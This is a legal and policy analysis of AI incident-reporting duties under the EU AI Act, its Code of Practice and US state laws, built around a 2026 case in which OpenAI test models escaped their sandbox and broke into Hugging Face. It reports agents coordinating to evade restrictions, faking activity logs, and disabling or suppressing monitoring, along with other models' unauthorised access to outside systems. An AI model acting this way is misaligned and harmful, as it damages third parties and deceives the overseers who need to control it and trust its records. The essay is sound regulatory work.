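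The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement printed with the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models, for instance by updating the threshold or giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

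The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* shows that the Act delayed the power to fine model providers. The Commission gained that power, and its other enforcement powers over these companies, on 2 August 2026. In the year between those dates, a developer that hid a serious incident was breaking the law but could not be fined for it.

### What counts as a serious incident

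Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it causes at least one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly:

- someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health
- critical infrastructure, or the way it is run, suffers disruption that is both serious and irreversible
- someone breaches duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights
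- property or the environment suffers serious harm

A single death triggers the EU reporting duty, even if the system contributed to it only indirectly. If a chatbot told a patient to take ten times the right dose and the patient died, the developer would probably have to report it. The same death would probably fall outside all four categories of critical safety incident in California's SB 53.

Other parts of the definition are harder to apply. Power cuts usually end within hours, so a developer could argue that a blackout was serious but not irreversible. The fundamental-rights category could cover anything from unlawful discrimination to a leak of personal data, and has no minimum number of victims. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about how serious an incident must be. This academic article is about the rules for high-risk systems, which use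 the same definition.

The Commission has done little to clarify this for model developers. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the draft guidance on serious incidents the Commission published in September 2025 covers only high-risk systems, not the duty in Article 55.

### A definition written for AI systems

The definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 binds the providers of models. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. Different companies often make the model and the system.

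Suppose a software firm builds a hospital triage assistant on another company's model, and the assistant sends home a patient who then dies. This is a serious incident because a system malfunctioned and someone died. But Article 55 does not specify how closely the model must be connected with the death for its developer to have to report it. The fault might lie in the model's medical reasoning, or in the software firm's decision to cut off the patient's notes after the first page. Under the Code, the developer must report if its model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly. That would cover faulty medical reasoning, and arguably the cut-off notes.

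Theft of a model fits the definition less well. If criminals copy a model's weights from its developer's servers, an AI system need not have malfunctioned, and nobody has yet been hurt. The Code still treats serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, as reportable. A developer that wanted to conceal a theft could point out that, under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. The Commission could reply that losing weights worth billions of euros is serious harm to property, and that signatories must interpret the Code in light of its purpose. The Commission has the better argument, especially against a company that signed the Code, but no court has settled the question.

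The definition better fits a separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, these providers must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. They have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if it disrupted critical infrastructure or harmed people's collective interests across several countries. Before telling the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. Article 55 has no such safeguard for evidence. Companies do not have to comply with Article 73 yet, because an amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according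 to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the chapter that classifies and regulates these systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it has no high-risk systems to cover until the classification rules apply.

### Incidents before a model's release

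Developers test their most capable models, and often use them internally, for months before selling them. It is unclear whether Article 55 covers an incident during that time, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If an unreleased model broke out of its test environment and damaged another company's servers, its developer could argue that the duty did not yet apply.

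Other passages support the opposite reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's preamble, says a provider should report a serious incident caused by the development or use of its model. Companies must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Signatories of the Code promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development.

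Together these passages make a good case for reporting an incident that occurs shortly before a planned release. The case is weaker for a model the developer never intends to sell, because a recital can help interpret a definition but cannot override it. California's law covers internal use more clearly, since it requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from that use.

### The Code's deadlines

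Commitment 9 of the Code turns "without undue delay" into four deadlines for a first report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline | Named in the Act's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks, theft of weights, or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days | No |
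| A person's death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Yes |

The reporting period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The developer must report if it has established a causal link between the model and the harm, or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood".

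Suppose an AI agent wrecks a regional water company's pumps on 1 March, and the supply cannot be restored. On 5 March, the company tells a developer that the agent was running on the developer's model. On 12 March, the developer's engineers find the command that wrecked the pumps in their logs. The developer knew of its model's involvement on 5 March and had good reason to suspect a causal link, so its report is due by 7 March and will be at least five days late if it waits for the engineers to finish.

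The Code's glossary does not define "aware", so a developer might argue that it was not aware until 12 March. That argument is weak here because the count starts with awareness of the model's involvement, even if the developer is still investigating the cause. It would be stronger if the first warning were an anonymous post on social media. The Code also allows developers to miss the deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", a term the reporting commitment does not explain.

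The Code does more than the state laws to make developers look for incidents. Signatories must review sources such as police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases. They must also tell users and companies that build on their models how to report problems, either to the developer or to the authorities. A developer would find it hard to justify not knowing about the broken pumps if the region's newspapers had named its model.

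### What the reports must contain

The first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the available evidence of its role. The developer must also explain what it has done or plans to do in response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. It records in the report anything it doesn't yet know, which addresses the complaint from California's business groups that a company may not have all the facts by the deadline.

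Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days after it is resolved, the developer must send a final report that adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. In the water company example, if the developer reported on 7 March and resolved the incident on 20 April, it would have to send an update by 4 April and a final report by 19 June. California doesn't require these updates or a final report.

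The final report must also describe any connected patterns the developer has noticed, such as near misses, which the Code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss does not need its own report. If a model repeatedly disabled its monitoring software during ordinary work but caused no harm, Commitment 9 would not require a report to the AI Office, though the developer would have to tell California if this materially increased catastrophic risk. The AI Office might still learn of it from signatories' separate reports on how they assess and reduce their models' risks.

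On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, which follows the list in Commitment 9 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission hoped the form would make reporting more consistent (MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). Inconsistency was a problem at General Motors, which filed similar ignition failures under three different headings. But the law firm act legal found that the form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final (*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). That could make a missing update harder to spot.

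Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with EU data-protection law, where reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a sanction, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The Code does not promise immunity, so a developer that reports an incident could still be fined for the failures that led to it. The Act's confidentiality rules give developers more reassurance, because they protect trade secrets and other information that companies supply under Article 55. As in the United States, the public may therefore learn little from the reports.

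### How long developers must keep records

Signatories must keep all relevant information they gather under Commitment 9 for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. They must also keep detailed descriptions of their model evaluations, with the results, for at least ten years after releasing the model.

These rules would help an investigator who suspected concealment. If a developer claimed it first suspected its model on 12 March, the water company's message of 5 March should still be on file. The ten-year rule resembles the duty to keep test records that New York dropped from its bill. Neither California nor New York has a general duty of either kind.

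The Code's drafters explained that information about an incident is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of the harm. They wanted developers to track relevant information before anything goes wrong. But Commitment 9 does not list the logs that a developer must save or require it to record every action of every model, so a developer that logs little will have few records to keep.

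### Developers that have not signed the Code

By May 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed.

A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still report serious incidents. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It could design its own reporting procedure and deadlines, which the Commission would presumably compare with the Code's. Christoph notes that non-signatories can also expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

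The Code's voluntary status also affects companies that signed it. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act, but missing the Code's five-day deadline does not in itself break the Act. The Commission would have to show that the developer reported with "undue delay". That should be easy if the developer promised to report within five days and took five weeks, but harder if it took six days.

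### Fines for negligence and misleading answers

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with no sales could therefore be fined up to €15 million for hiding an incident, while the US state laws would not penalise it at all.

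The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It does not need to prove concealment, so it could fine a company whose staff carelessly left an incident in a backlog. Honda's failure to fill in the date on its claim files would probably have met this test, although its auditor found no sign of deliberate concealment. A company that took reasonable care and still missed an incident should escape a fine.

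The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, so hiding an incident for two years should bring a larger fine than reporting it two weeks late. The Commission must also consider any commitments the company made in the Code. Before deciding, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The company can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

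The same maximum fine applies to a company that ignores a formal request for information or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A formal request is therefore useful to the Commission even when it is unclear whether an event was a serious incident. A developer might decide in good faith that it did not have to report a model's escape from a test. But if the Commission asks for a list of all such escapes, the developer can be fined for leaving one out.

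### Powers to demand documents and restrict models

*Article 91* lets the European Commission request information from providers without suing them. It can ask for the documents they must draw up under the Act and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if they mislead the Commission. Cal OES has no comparable power under SB 53.

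If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* of the Act. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. An evaluation could show whether the model can still behave as the company described in an incident report. It would reveal less about what happened on a particular day, for which investigators need the logs.

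Finally, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. That could hurt a company that earns much of its revenue from one model more than a fine would, just as losing its permits hurt Cruise more than its penalties did. However, the European Commission's text of *Article 93* expressly allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover duties such as technical documentation, but does not mention Article 55. The Commission may therefore be unable to use that clause to order a developer to file a missing incident report. It can still demand the same information under Article 91 and fine the developer for not reporting.

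### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU. Mätzler described the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and saw the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

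It also opened a confidential whistleblower tool for staff and others who work with AI providers, as the Code's lead drafters had recommended in 2025. Through a second new channel, companies that build products on a model can complain if they think its developer has broken Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). In the water company example, the firm that built the agent could alert the Commission if the model's developer stayed silent.

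By then the AI Office had a case to pursue. OpenAI had confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. The requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the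 Act covered the incidents.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. If the Commission still had to ask how many incidents there had been, the reporting duty had probably not given it complete information, though some of these questions may have been meant to check what the companies had already disclosed.

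The Commission does not appear to have fined either company by early December. It has said it prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers when those are not enough. Three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders in an open letter to go further if necessary, by evaluating models, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also argued that the EU relies too heavily on developers' own declarations and needs the capacity to verify them, for instance by checking evaluation results.

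That will require more staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, to employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the AI Office's staff grows more slowly than the number of models it supervises, it could accept developers' reports without checking them, as NHTSA did with carmakers' early-warning reports.

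## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the AI laws

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. California officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law did. OpenAI announced its role anyway, but a company that wanted to hide a similar intrusion could have used the same gaps in the law.

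### Who knew, and when

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. Although nobody had told them to attack a real company, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

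Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and described it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff could tell that the attacker was an AI agent, but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the attack to its models some days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and announced this on 21 July.

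OpenAI had received earlier warnings. It has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. On 5 August, two of its staff told a security conference that many copies of its models had used an internal system as a shared message board to exchange ways around their restrictions. Küsters recounts in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's monitoring missed this for about two months, until an unrelated outage led engineers to it. They cleared the board, but a model still running rebuilt it within two days, and the renewed cooperation led to the break-in at Hugging Face. On this account, OpenAI knew before the intrusion that its models were working together to get around their restrictions.

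It is harder to establish what else the company knew. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission and reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question. Under a reporting duty, the answer would determine whether a report was late.

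### Applying SB 53

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable. The facts fit the Act's four categories as follows:

| Category in SB 53 | What happened | Reportable? |
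|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The models carried out a cyberattack without human direction, but there were no deaths and no reports of damage near $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the models, but nobody was hurt | No |
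| Deceiving the developer, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked parts of their own activity logs during a hacking test | Arguably |

Snow was right about weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control, but the deception category is harder to rule out because METR found that the agents had faked some of their logs. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED's reading seems too broad, because the Act exempts deception only in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking.

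OpenAI could reply that trickery is to be expected in a hacking test, and that its staff did not see concealment as the main problem. It could also deny that the faked logs showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, a judgement the Act leaves to the developer. But hundreds of agents hiding some of their activity and then attacking another company together is fairly strong evidence of increased risk. Snow spoke roughly two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the logs.

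A later disclosure fits the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exemption for tests would not apply. OpenAI may have reported this to Cal OES, but the public would not know because such reports are confidential.

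If the deception category applied to the Hugging Face case, the 15-day reporting period might have started when engineers found the message board. The state could then have received a warning before the intrusion or soon after it. If discovery instead meant when OpenAI linked the attack to its own models, the report would have been due by 5 August at the latest.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 fitted these facts much better, because it set no risk test for deception and counted financial damage from a loss of control. Hugging Face almost certainly spent money investigating the attack and securing its systems. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion too.

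Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was "no secret" that when SB 53 passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Because the reporting trigger is so narrow, Cal OES cannot tell whether a company that has sent no reports had nothing to report or is hiding something.

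### Applying the New York and Illinois laws

If the RAISE Act had been in force in July, it probably would not have required a report either. Again, only the deception category could apply. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

The shorter deadline would have mattered only if the deception category applied. OpenAI had enough facts by 21 July, when it announced that its models were responsible, so a report to New York would have been due by 24 July at the latest. It might have been due weeks earlier if the message board already supported a reasonable belief that the agents were deceiving OpenAI in a way that increased catastrophic risk. The same would be true in Illinois, where an outside auditor might later have asked why OpenAI's monitoring missed the message board,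 because audits there cover whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

New York's original bill of June 2025 would probably have covered the intrusion. It had a category for the critical failure of a technical control, and a test environment that fails to contain models with strong hacking abilities fits that category.

### Applying the EU duty

The EU reporting duty depends on whether the intrusion caused one of the harms that make an incident serious, and on whether the AI Act applies to models under test.

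Nobody died or fell ill, and it would be hard to argue that the intrusion irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Taking personal data might have breached EU rules that protect fundamental rights, but in July it was still unclear whether the models had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. The Commission could also argue that stealing credentials and breaking into a company's systems seriously harms the company's property.

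Fischer and Presta say that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably would not cover the attack, and that the Commission guidance that includes cybersecurity breaches is not binding. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, does list serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

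Commentators also dispute whether the Act covered the models at all. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Küsters, of the think tank CEP, concludes that the intrusion likely falls outside the reporting duty because the evaluation was internal and the model unreleased. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, points out that Sol is a released product available there.

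The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although it is unclear how that applies to a model that escapes from a test meant to be contained. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might itself count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

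OpenAI probably had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, since one of the models was already on sale and OpenAI had promised in the Code to treat serious breaches as reportable. The argument would be much weaker if all the models had been unreleased and the company had not signed the Code. Companies usually run their most demanding tests before a release, so the next intrusion could easily involve only unreleased models.

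### What OpenAI told Brussels

OpenAI did report the intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The date of the report does not appear to be public. Foo (2026) of Reuters quoted a Commission official who said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission something by 21 July, but this could have been an informal briefing before it filed the report.

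The legal basis for the report is also uncertain. The obvious candidate is Article 55, which sets the duty to report serious incidents, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that the Commission had not disclosed when OpenAI filed its report or under which provision. Hennis took the report to concern a German website that OpenAI's agents had occupied, while Euractiv found that OpenAI had not reported that incident. Euractiv is more reliable on this point because it spoke to the Commission directly.

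Hennis also suggests that a company can safely report an event the law may not cover, since a report under the Code is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI had good reason to report the intrusion after publicly calling it unprecedented.

On 28 July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog. His complaint seems to contradict the Commission official, but both could be right. Companies report to the AI Office, not to members of the European Parliament such as Benifei, so the Commission may have known before 21 July while Benifei and the public did not.

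OpenAI has been selective in what it reports to the AI Office. In September, independent security researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about RubyGems. Euractiv inferred that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

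The AI Office later sent OpenAI formal questions about the intrusion. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI, even for a clear failure to report in July.

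### Similar incidents at other companies

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 past runs of cybersecurity tests, according to TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026). It found that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations, with the earliest case in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Meta has also disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

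More cases emerged in the autumn, some of them much less dangerous. Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites and in July had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable.

| Incident in 2026 | How it came to light | Delay |
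|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models access three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic reviews its old tests | Up to about three months |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German website in May | Reuters investigates | About four months |
| OpenAI's agents target RubyGems in May | Security researchers publish their findings | About four months |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face detects the attack, and OpenAI identifies its models | Five days between the two companies' announcements |
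| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police in July | Anthropic detects it | Two months |
| An OpenAI agent breaches a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | OpenAI emails a general government inbox | A month after OpenAI discovered it |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside laboratory's test | *The Wall Street Journal* asks Google for comment | Nearly two months |

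In four of these seven cases, outsiders discovered the incident or prompted the company to disclose it. The true share of incidents that companies disclose unprompted could be much lower than in this table, which cannot include any they have kept secret.

After the Medicare breach, OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first, according to Fischer and Presta. A deadline that starts when a company has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is meant to prevent this kind of delay. But the New York and Illinois deadlines would have helped only if the breach had fitted one of their narrow categories. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, which may shorten delays but leaves the company to decide what to disclose.

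### Powers that do not depend on a reporting duty

State and federal authorities responded using older, broader powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). The subpoena did not depend on OpenAI having broken the reporting rule.

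On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He argued that the company was a public nuisance under state law because its practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta also called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. He asked the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

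Bonta can win on either ground without proving that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline, so the lawsuit avoids SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. A public nuisance may be hard to prove, however, because much of the danger he describes has not yet caused harm. The deception claim looks easier if he can show that OpenAI made specific promises about monitoring that it knew it was not keeping.

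OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. His reply addresses the claim about secrecy better than the claim about unsafe testing.

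Pusateri's complaint also points to a problem with relying on voluntary disclosure. Some of the evidence Bonta cited came from OpenAI's publications, including its admission that agents had disabled monitoring. A company that had kept quiet might have avoided the lawsuit. A broader reporting duty would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet, since every developer would have to disclose similar incidents or risk a penalty.

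A separate lawsuit over the intrusion asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. It argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct, a claim the company says is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A criminal case would be difficult because, as Fischer and Presta explain, the main federal law on computer crime requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and in these incidents the models acted on their own.

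Members of Congress also demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success. The Federal Trade Commission, which had more power to compel cooperation, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. No federal law clearly requires AI developers to report a breakout, but the commission can act under its general authority over unfair and deceptive business practices.

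These investigations can reveal what happened and lead to changes, but authorities started them after incidents became public. They are a poor substitute for a reporting duty when the victim does not notice an attack and the developer says nothing.

### Proposals to widen incident reporting

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called on governments to force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, when the Hugging Face intrusion took place. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks throughout development, The Next Web reported.

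OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and probably some of Anthropic's cases. It would probably not cover the German website or the false tip to the police, since neither seems to have involved confidential information. It might also exclude cases where agents disabled OpenAI's monitoring, because no third party was involved. California would then receive reports of attacks on other companies but could miss the internal deception that preceded them.

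Calvin welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. He also found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", given the company's behaviour at the time. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised AI companies for complaining about an irresponsible race while fighting reasonable regulation.

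Another objection is that the proposal could protect OpenAI's lead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites the chief executive Darren Kimura, who said large companies may already have the systems and money to absorb the cost, while their competitors may not. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and computing power and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

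Kimura's objection is reasonable for continuous monitoring and stronger security, which could cost a small developer a larger share of its budget. But it applies much less to reporting, because a company needs only a few pages to describe an incident it already knows about. California could therefore widen the list of reportable incidents without adopting everything OpenAI proposed. Even the costlier rules may be justified for a small company whose models can break into other companies' systems, since the victims suffer the same harm whatever the developer's revenue.

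In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better rules later. They expect incidents like these to become more frequent and consequential, and examine how California should sort the information it receives about them. The Act does not yet seem to gather evidence well, because the evidence in the Hugging Face case came from voluntary disclosures. The report may influence how the state applies the law, since one of its authors now works for Cal OES. Another now works for Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

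California's Government Operations Agency went further on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations:

- The state would expand incident reporting.
- It would set baseline safety standards itself instead of letting each company write its own.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
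- Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

Independent testing could help the state find incidents that a company had missed or hidden, unlike the self-monitoring by developers that OpenAI requested. But it would cost more and take longer to set up, and California would probably need new legislation for most of the package. The legislature could change the reporting rule sooner by restoring the July 2025 wording on deception.

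The EU may not need a new law to close its own gap. Küsters recommends that the Commission clarify how companies should report serious incidents that occur in pre-release testing, for instance through the Code of Practice or guidance on Article 55. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations. Guidance would be faster than amending the Act, but a developer could challenge it in court by arguing that the exemption for research and testing applies. Lagodinsky told MLex that the EU would have to update the Act if that exemption turned out to cover models that escape a test.

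## How the duties compare: triggers, deadlines, records and penalties

The three state AI laws share one definition of a reportable incident, but the older duties on cars and medical products use very different triggers. The duties also differ in what a company must know before a report is due, which records it must keep and what penalties it faces for not reporting.

| Duty | Trigger | Knowledge standard | Deadline | Record retention | Confidentiality | Maximum civil penalty | Criminal liability |
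|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car defect notice | Company decides that a defect affects safety | Actual knowledge and a good-faith decision | 5 working days | 10 years | Public, since a recall follows | About $139 million per related series | None for missing the deadline |
| Early-warning reports on cars | Claims, complaints and field reports arrive | Receipt | Quarterly | 5 years, or 10 for many documents | Death, injury and damage claims public, most other data secret | About $139 million per related series | Up to 15 years for misleading NHTSA about a defect that killed or seriously injured someone |
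| Medical devices | Device may have contributed to death or serious injury, or a malfunction could do so next time | What any employee knows or the company could reasonably find out | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | 2 years or the device's expected life, if longer | Mostly public | About $2.4 million per proceeding | Up to 1 year without proof of intent, 3 years with it |
| Drugs | Serious reaction that the label does not list | Receipt, whatever the cause | 15 days | 10 years | Mostly public | No set fine, but the FDA can withdraw approval | As for devices |
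| Self-driving and driver-assistance crashes | Crash with the system recently engaged and specified harm | Notice from any source, even unverified | 5 days, or monthly for minor crashes | None of its own | Public, except three items | $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million | As for early-warning reports |
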